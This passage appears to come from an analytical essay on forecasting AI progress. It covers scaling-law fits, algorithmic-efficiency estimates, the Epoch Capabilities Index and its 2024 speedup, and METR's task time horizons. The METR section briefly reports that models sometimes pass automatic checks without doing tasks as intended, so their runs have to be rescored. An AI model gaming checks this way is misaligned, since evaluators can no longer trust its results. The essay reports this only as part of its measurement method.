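Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, with a range from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on the GSM8K word problems. But if compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes only about 14 months. The models in the study also shared one training recipe, whereas a public forecast covers models from many developers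 whose recipes keep changing.

Other researchers predict the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues found this less accurate because errors in the two steps compound. But the choice of intermediate measure seems to matter a great deal. In one example from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), predicting accuracy from loss gave a typical error of 0.13, on a scale where a perfect score is 1, while predicting it from the best alternative measure gave an error of 0.02.

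*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. For example, CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another that used more answer options.

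The 39% figure comes from a strict definition. Lourie and colleagues required a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and classed an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, which avoided the hardest part of the problem. A forecaster can do the same for a benchmark on which models already score well, but not for a new test on which every model scores near zero. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of benchmark scores from scale as an open challenge.

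### Scaling curves with breaks

If one power law doesn't fit, the obvious next step is to join several. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for doing so, which with a single break is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is usually an error or a loss, and x is compute, the number of parameters, or the amount of data. The constant a is the level that y approaches as x grows without limit, and b sets the height of the curve. The break occurs around x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and y − a falls as x^(−c₀). When x is far above d, that factor is approximately (x/d)^(−c₁), so y − a falls as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)). Each further break adds another factor of the same kind.

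Suppose the exponent is 0.05 before a break and 0.10 after it. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes 11% of the reducible error before the break and 21% after it. A forecaster who knows only the first segment and extends it to a hundred times the compute at the break would expect 79% of the reducible error at the break to remain, but only 63% would.

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four older ones by fitting each to results at small scales and testing it on larger ones. Theirs gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. In the test at Apple, however, it had an average error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the simpler law. It was more accurate than the simpler law on six of the twelve benchmarks, but its misses tended to be larger. Because it has six constants to estimate instead of two, fitting it can produce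 a bend where the data contain only noise.

The formula describes a break much better than it predicts one. Caballero and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of four-digit addition examples and found a sharp break at about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only if their data included runs with at least 720. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had unlimited training runs, and still needed data up to about 415. If a break is sharp enough, even perfect measurements from well below it can't be used to predict it.

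Researchers still use curves of this kind. *RoboJEPA* (2026) applies the one-break formula to models for robotics, and describes a 2026 extension by Caballero and colleagues that treats model size and training data as separate inputs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits pretraining loss with the sum of two power laws:

L(C) = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

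If b and e are positive, this curve can only flatten, because the term with the smaller exponent dominates at large scale. A forecaster who chooses it rules out acceleration before looking at the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that extrapolating any single fitted curve is inherently uncertain, and proposes a Bayesian method instead.

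### Estimating the gain per unit of compute

A score that combines many benchmarks has a clearer relation to compute than scores on most single tasks do. Ho and colleagues use such a score as the capability C in their equation C = k·ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b represents algorithmic quality. At their central estimate of k = 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units to C, about 70% of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

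Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues had enough scores for only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each. They measured the slope within each family and used it to calculate b for frontier models of different dates. An algorithmic gain of Δb raises capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(Δb/k), which gives the fourth column of the table. The last two columns apply each family's estimates to compute that grows fivefold a year and to compute that stays constant.

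| Family | k | Yearly algorithmic gain, Δb | Yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability | Yearly capability gain, compute growing fivefold | Yearly capability gain, compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 0.59 | 0.40 |

When confidence intervals are included, the yearly fall in required compute ranges from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The range is wide because k is in the denominator of an exponent, so a modest error in k becomes a large error in the result. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it.

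The yearly gain in capability is far more stable. At the central estimates, fivefold compute growth accounts for 0.27 of the 0.57 units gained each year. Lowering the compute coefficient from 0.168 to 0.12 reduces that contribution to 0.19. If the contribution from algorithms stays at 0.30, the total falls to 0.49, and progress seems to be 14% slower.

But that calculation is inconsistent, because the estimate of 0.30 is itself a remainder that depends on k:

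Δb = ΔC − k·Δ ln F

If each unit of compute accounts for less of the observed rise, algorithms must account for more. Refitting with the LLaMA 3.1 slope therefore raises the algorithmic term, Δb, to 0.40 and brings the total back to 0.59. All three model families give almost the same total because each fit has to match the same historical rise.

An error in k therefore hardly affects a forecast in which compute keeps growing at its past rate, but it matters if that rate changes. If compute stopped growing, progress would be 0.26 units a year under the LLaMA 2 estimates and 0.40 under the LLaMA 3.1 estimates, although both sets of estimates fit the past equally well.

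Ho and colleagues also warn that k itself may change as algorithms improve. Their equation treats an algorithmic advance as a rise in b, which moves the whole line of capability against log compute upward. The advance then saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If a new recipe has slope k′ and intercept b′ instead, the saving at a compute level F is

ln(saving) = (k′/k − 1)·ln F + (b′ − b)/k

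and it grows with F whenever k′ is greater than k. A recipe that raised k by 10% would save 2.5 times as much at 10²⁵ operations as at 10²¹. Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test for this, and assume that k is constant.

### Improvements that are worth more at larger scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study led by Anson Ho, estimated that better algorithms had made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the improvements responsible by removing them from a small modern model in experiments.

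That model was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They removed or replaced its activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimiser, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Combined, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, brings the total to about 76, which is still about 290 times too small.

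To see whether the gains depend on scale, they trained Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, they found

Transformer loss ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss ∝ C^(−0.067)

A tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the Transformer's remaining loss and 14% of the LSTM's. The Transformer's efficiency advantage therefore nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance and 29-fold at a stronger one, and extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives 77-fold. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the newer version, so the later refinements helped about equally at every scale.

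Their other example concerns how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. A 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues put most of any increase into the model. With ten times the compute, the model became 5.4 times larger and the data 1.9 times larger. The 2022 Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, increases both in roughly equal proportion. Using published formulas for loss, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule saved a factor of 3.7 in compute at 2023 budgets of about 10²² operations. By the same formula, the saving from this switch grows with the budget and reaches a factor of about 46 at 10²⁵ operations.

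Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, which is still short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule for a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At a compute budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

The measured pace of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the older algorithm chosen for comparison. One example is a series of Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, with each model given more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. The 63% comes from growth in compute, so a forecaster who extrapolates it as algorithmic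 progress is assuming that compute will keep growing.

### Objections to the finding

Extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The 2023 budgets are more than ten thousand times larger than the biggest experiments, so small errors in the exponents have large effects. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that range, and the rise from 7.9-fold to 29-fold does not depend on extrapolating to 2023. The conclusion that scale matters is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

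The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their Transformer exponent agrees with other work using the same tokenizer. They ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more for recent models than changes in architecture.

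*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in the exponents and judged the effect negligible. A statistical model that allowed only this kind of algorithmic progress predicted held-out results about as well as a model with none. The method may have been poorly suited to finding the effect, because it tested for a steady change in the exponents over time, whereas the change from LSTMs to Transformers was a single switch. In historical data, newer algorithms also tend to be used with more compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues avoided that problem by training both kinds of network over the same range of compute.

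### Forecasts when compute growth slows

If compute growth slows, a forecast based on constant k subtracts only the direct contribution of compute. Should some algorithmic gains also need growing compute, they will shrink too. Let s be the share of the yearly algorithmic gain that depends on compute growth, and assume for simplicity that this share shrinks in proportion to it. With g for the yearly growth of ln F and g₀ for its past value, the pace of progress is

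ΔC = k·g + Δb·(1 − s + s·g/g₀)

The table uses k = 0.168, Δb = 0.297 and past growth of fivefold a year. Growth of 2.2-fold a year is half as fast on a log scale.

| Share of algorithmic gains that depends on compute growth | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute grows 2.2-fold a year | Compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 88% | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

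The rows all give the same rate of progress while compute grows at its old pace, so past data from a period of steady growth can't show which row is right. Halving compute growth slows progress by 24% in the first row and by 47% in the last.

The last row is not a forecast that follows from Gundlach and colleagues' work, because their 88% covers 2012 to 2023 and uses LSTMs as the baseline. Ho and colleagues estimate k from LLaMA models, which are Transformers, so the steeper slope of Transformers is already part of k, not Δb. The relevant share is the one for improvements made since the LLaMA models, including reinforcement learning, and neither paper measures it. Measuring it would require training models with old and new recipes at several scales and comparing the slopes.

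*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, and uses an extreme case to explain what that could mean. With T for training compute and A for the quality of algorithms, it replaces the usual assumption that capability equals A × T with

capability = min(A, T) × T

While training compute (T) is greater than algorithmic progress (A), better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, capability is T², and better algorithms have no further effect until T exceeds A again. Under this assumption, even a sudden leap in algorithms from automated AI research would produce only a limited gain.

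The same paper suggests another explanation for the historical pattern, which is that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, a slowdown in compute would give them a reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale, and progress would fall by less than the historical share implies. Gundlach and colleagues describe an opposing effect, in which a shortage of compute makes some improvements harder to discover because those that help only at large scale can look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment.

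## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the faster trend since 2024

The capability scores in Ho and colleagues' equation for compute come from the first version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts language models from 2023 to the latest releases on one series, and the slope of that series roughly doubled in 2024. Whether a forecaster should extend the faster slope depends on what caused it.

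### How Epoch AI builds the index

Ho and colleagues fitted the original version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores, or an average of seven per model. Epoch AI ran five benchmarks itself, using a consistent set-up for each. Scores on the other 33 came from outside sources, where the set-up often varied from model to model. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores and agents that developers had built for one particular benchmark. The fit uses no information about release dates or compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily.

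Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every benchmark's slope. The 2025 paper therefore gives WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models score 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 points on the public index. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive.

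By mid-2026 Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks in the index. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that the index ranked 198 models that June, with Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. Forecasters therefore need to use the same version of the index for the forecast and the result, or allow for a revision of a point or two.

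### The first forecast and the 2024 break

Among models that set a record on release, capability rose by 0.55 of the paper's units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extended that trend by three years to forecast a capability of around 4.4, or roughly 192 public points, in October 2028. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

Ho and colleagues also tested how the method would have done at the start of September 2024, a date they chose because it was the hardest for the method. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length ("reasoning models"), and from October 2024 onwards every model that set a record was a reasoning model. The line fell short of what models achieved over the next year.

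Ho and colleagues describe the shortfall as slight, but its size depends heavily on the first models in the fit. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, a line fitted to the five record-holders from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 131 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Adding one earlier model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, makes the line much steeper and raises the forecast to 140, because GPT-4 came out less than three weeks later and scored 16 points more.

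Ho and colleagues estimated the date of the break from data that included the later models, and placed it in April 2024. Growth was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. The ratio of the two slopes was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had chosen for an acceleration. Their forecast for 2028 used neither slope and added 1.65 units over three years. At 0.689 units a year, it would have added 2.07, which is about 10 points more on the public scale.

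Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the public scale, with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Only 17 models set records in those four years, so the estimates are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the models and refitted the line, the middle 90% of ratios of the later slope to the earlier one ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the middle 90% of break dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The line with a break did better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters. Epoch AI did not compare it with a smooth curve, so it remained unclear whether progress had changed pace at one date or had been speeding up all along.

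### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI made that comparison on four measures of capability. The first was the public index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The others were the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and another built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A third had separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a fourth was a line that could have one break. The other four were smooth curves that bend upwards: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential.

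A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data they had not yet seen. Its method, expanding-window cross-validation, works as follows:

1. Take only the data up to an early cut-off, which was June 2024 for the public index.
2. Fit every curve to those data and use it to predict later scores.
3. Record the typical error over the six months after the cut-off.
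4. Add the next observation and repeat until the data run out.

Epoch AI chose the curve with the lowest average error, then removed observations one at a time or in blocks to see whether the choice changed. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which used only the main numbered releases from three large developers.

The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the public index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well. The comparison is good evidence against a single straight line, but it doesn't show how fast future growth will be.

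Epoch AI's September 2026 update suggests why separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit so well. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points higher, which equals about nine months of progress at the older pace. It then rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning line. A single line with a bend can't represent the 4.7-point jump, and a smooth curve has to spread it over many months.

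The jump may also explain why the estimated break came five months before the first reasoning models. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the older line in early February 2024. A fit that forces the two segments to join has to bend early enough to reach the higher scores that follow, so it would put the break between February and September even if nothing had changed until September.

The separate lines rely on hindsight. Epoch AI chose the two categories after seeing the jump, and a forecaster in the summer of 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to. The categories also depend partly on release date, since the September update counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Several other things changed in the same few months, including how much computation models used while answering and how much reinforcement learning went into their training.

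On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A lack of data may also explain the result, since the scores cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

### The size of the change and the scores of 2026

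The older pace depends heavily on GPT-4, which held the top position for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026). No later model has led for a third as long. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 when it took the lead in February 2024. The line through the ten non-reasoning record-holders, starting with GPT-4, rises by 6.4 points a year, compared with 10.8 when GPT-4 is left out.

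| Data and method | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, joined segments, converted to public points | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, joined segments, models to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, separate lines, data of September 2026 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| The same separate lines without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |

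The last row probably understates the change. Its older trend line starts at the end of a year in which the record score barely rose, so it covers only the faster growth that followed. The fits that go back to 2021 give an older pace of about 8 points a year, although the scores of those early models are very uncertain. A little under 2 seems the most reasonable estimate for the ratio of the newer pace to the older one, but a single model can change it a lot.

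The later pace has held up well. A line through the reasoning models that set records up to GPT-5, in August 2025, rises by 14 points a year, and one through the records from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, rises by about 17. By 1 September, no model had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.5, though the trend line had reached 165. A forecaster could easily have taken this lull for the start of a slowdown.

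According to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November. The trend line fitted in September predicted 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend. One such score is only weak evidence that progress has sped up again, but it is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

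Some of the 2026 scores also depend on how testers handle refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that safety filters blocked some of the model's answers. Testers could then let the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer or count the task as a failure. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index. If a tester counted all of these as failures, Fable 5 could score at most about 92%.

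### Explanations for the faster trend

The most common argument that the faster pace is temporary is that progress would be fast while reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, then slow down once it used a large share. Suppose a developer starts by spending 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Raising this to 10% adds only 9% to the total, and raising it to 100% adds another 82%. By then, the developer has increased reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold while only about doubling the total. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

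This argument implies that progress should have begun to slow in the second half of 2025, as the phase when reinforcement learning used little compute compared with pretraining came to an end. In notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The table shows what different accounts imply for 2026. It uses the two lines from September, and the third row assumes that the pace fell back when GPT-5 came out.

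| Account | Record on 9 June 2026 | Record on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The older trend simply continued | 144 | 146 |
| One jump in September 2024, then the older pace | 148 | 151 |
| Faster pace until August 2025, then the older pace | 155 | 158 |
| Faster pace throughout | 162 | 168 |
| Actual record | 162.5 | 174 |

The fourth row matches the June score because Epoch AI fitted the line to scores up to that month. The November score is a better test, and all the accounts without a lasting rise in pace miss it by at least 16 points. The third account does better if the older pace was actually 10.8 points a year. It would then give 159 for June, which is close to the actual score, and 164 for November, which is still 10 points too low.

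These data are evidence against a general slowdown by late 2026, but they don't show that reinforcement learning kept producing the same gains. Its contribution could have shrunk while another driver, such as better pretraining, made up the difference. The index measures only their combined effect, so a forecaster would need to know how much compute developers used for each stage of training, and how much it improved capabilities, to separate the two.

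More frequent releases could also make the line steeper. The article in The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. When developers release more often, the public record follows their progress with a shorter delay, and the recent period contributes more points to the fit. Epoch AI adjusted for the uneven number of points by drawing straight lines between successive records and fitting the curves to daily values, and it still found an acceleration.

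A shorter delay also can't keep the slope steep for long. At 14 points a year, shortening the delay by six months would raise the record by 7 points once, while the record has risen by 48 points since the end of 2023. Having more contenders also makes it more likely that one of them gets a luckily high score, but with 90% intervals of about three points either side, luck can account for only a few points.

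A simpler check is to look at the record once a year, so that the number of releases in between doesn't matter. The record rose by about 7 points in 2023, 16 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to 9 November. Progress has been uneven even within the faster period, and someone who compared only 2024 with 2025 would have concluded that it was slowing.

The choice of benchmarks also raises doubt about what kind of progress has sped up. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI also requires every benchmark in the index to have a score between 0 and 1, which excludes ratings based on people's preferences. Nearly all of the original 38 benchmarks have answers that a program can mark. If progress on work that is harder to mark had stayed at its old pace, the index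 would hardly show it.

Ho and colleagues ran two checks on the choice of benchmarks. In 100 runs that each dropped a random set of benchmarks, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared recent benchmarks on which AI companies had reported results with recent ones on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two months of progress at the later pace, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both results make it less likely that a few favoured tests produced the overall trend. But they don't separate tasks that a computer can check from tasks that it can't, because the index has so few of the latter.

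Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, even though a computer can check those tasks too, so having checkable answers does not seem to fully explain the faster trend. The gains may be largest on tasks that resemble the ones developers use in training, such as long programming jobs with tools. One test with a short history is weak evidence for this, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the index's growth rate to unfamiliar work.

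### How far joining benchmarks solves saturation

The index has no maximum score, but it still needs tests on which the best models score in the middle range. Models saturate these tests sooner when progress is faster. At 6 index points a year, the best models take about two years to go from 20% to 80% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and at 14 points a year they take eleven months. The same rise on WeirdML, which has a wider range of difficulty, takes two and a half years even at the faster pace.

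Scores on some hard tests pass through the middle range even more quickly. Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains its most difficult problems. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored below 10% on it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). GPT-5.5 reached about 75%, and in June 2026 Fable 5 reached 88%. Between the two Claude models, the score rose by more than 4 logits in under seven months, while the index rose by 12.5 points.

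While every model scores near zero on such a test, the fit can't determine how difficult the test is. Suppose the best model scores 2%, so that a(C − D) is −3.9. The test's difficulty is then 3.9 units above the model's capability if the slope a is 1, but only 1.95 units above if the slope is 2. Both slopes fit the 2% score equally well, but a model one unit more capable would score 5% with a slope of 1 and 13% with a slope of 2. The error matters most when a new model starts to do well. If the estimated difficulty is too high, the fit may overestimate that model's capability until later results correct the estimate.

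*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that capability estimates were more precise for the most capable models than for the least capable, contrary to Zhu's expectation. The typical standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth. The estimates come from a scale Zhu built to measure how fast AI prices have fallen for a given level of quality. It uses 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, mostly from Epoch AI's collection, and has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index.

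The explanation is that strong models have more test scores. When Zhu accounted for the number of scores per model, the analysis explained 69% of the variation in standard errors, up from 13%. Developers and independent testers concentrate on the newest and best models. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a contributor from Epoch likewise says that the organisation prioritises frontier models and covers smaller ones less evenly. An old, weak model with four scores can have a less certain position than a new one with twenty, even if several of the twenty are near a ceiling.

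This doesn't settle the matter for the few models that determine the trend, because the most capable fifth of the 782 models contains over 150, most of them well below the record. Zhu's statistical model also assumes that random errors are equally large in logits at every score, so scores of 95% and 50% on the same test count as equally informative. Ho and colleagues fit raw scores instead, which makes the information in a score proportional to the square of the curve's steepness, [a·S(1 − S)]². A score of 50% then carries about 28 times as much information as one of 95%. Zhu's method largely leaves out this loss of information from saturation, so the number of tests dominates the result.

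Epoch AI's own intervals narrow at first and then widen again towards the 2026 frontier.

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

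The intervals widen partly because the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed to set the scale, and uncertainty about other scores grows with distance from these anchors. But a shortage of informative tests would produce the same pattern. The interval for Fable 5 is as wide as about five months of progress at the current pace. Frontier scores are still more precise than those of most early models, but they are too uncertain for one or two releases to show a change in the trend's slope.

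A small standard error also doesn't rule out errors that many models share. Zhu's scale depends on ten benchmarks that link models from before and after July 2024. Of the nine that Zhu could test, six behaved differently for models from different release years, which could mean that newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models (the two versions had a correlation of 0.998). But it changed the distances between models enough to shrink the estimated yearly fall in log prices from 0.89 to 0.38, in an analysis that treated the capability estimates as exact.

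A slope ratio also depends on those distances. The estimated pace since 2025 seems fairly reliable, because the average capability of models on sale rose by about the same amount with and without the six tests. The comparison with earlier years is less reliable because it uses old benchmarks to connect the two periods. If newer models had seen those benchmarks in training, the index would make the 2024 speedup look larger than it was.

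## METR's time horizons: a test suite that ran short of long tasks

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, a unit that everyone knows, whereas a point on the Epoch index has meaning only within the index. Working time has no upper limit, but any set of tasks has a longest one. In early 2026 the best models reached the longest tasks METR had, so the newest part of the trend became the least certain, even though it matters most for a forecast.

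### From human times to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of the paper now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The tasks came from three collections: HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity; RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems; and 66 short software tasks. A program can score all of them.

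To measure how long tasks are, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

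METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. Staff look for runs in which the model passed the automatic check without doing the task as intended, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β is the drop in the log-odds of success each time t doubles. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR measures it by how long tasks take people.

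The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the horizon is h·2^(−1.39/β), where 1.39 is the logit of 0.8. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those estimates imply a β of about 0.4, so the curve is shallow. It predicts success on 63% of attempts at two-hour tasks, 43% at eight-hour tasks and 33% at sixteen-hour tasks.

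A model with a five-hour horizon can therefore fail shorter tasks and complete longer ones. Its 50% success rate on five-hour tasks is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

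### The 2025 forecast and the result for Claude Mythos Preview

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month within five years. The paper also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, and many forecasters have used a doubling time of about four months for the faster trend. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

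Both doubling times can be checked against a later model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Mythos Preview came out a little over 13 months later, in April 2026. Doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to 3.7 hours by then, and doubling every four months to about 10 hours. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

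Going from 59 minutes to 16 hours takes four doublings, or one every 3.3 months. The low end of the interval implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, and the high end implies 2.3 months. The seven-month trend was clearly too slow, since even the low end is more than twice its forecast. The four-month forecast lies inside the interval, so the result for this one model isn't enough to show that growth was faster than the four-month trend.

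METR had also changed the suite between the two measurements. This did not affect the starting point, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes on the newer tasks. Estimates for stronger models rose more, with GPT-5's increasing by 55%. Mythos Preview has no estimate on the older tasks, but if the change had raised its estimate by the same percentage as GPT-5's, 16 hours on the new suite would correspond to a little over 10 hours on the old one. That is almost exactly the four-month forecast, and the seven-month forecast would still be far too low.

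### Why the upper bound loosens first

When Mythos Preview arrived, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. The table shows how the intervals changed as models approached that limit. The last two columns give the factor between the estimate and each end of the interval.

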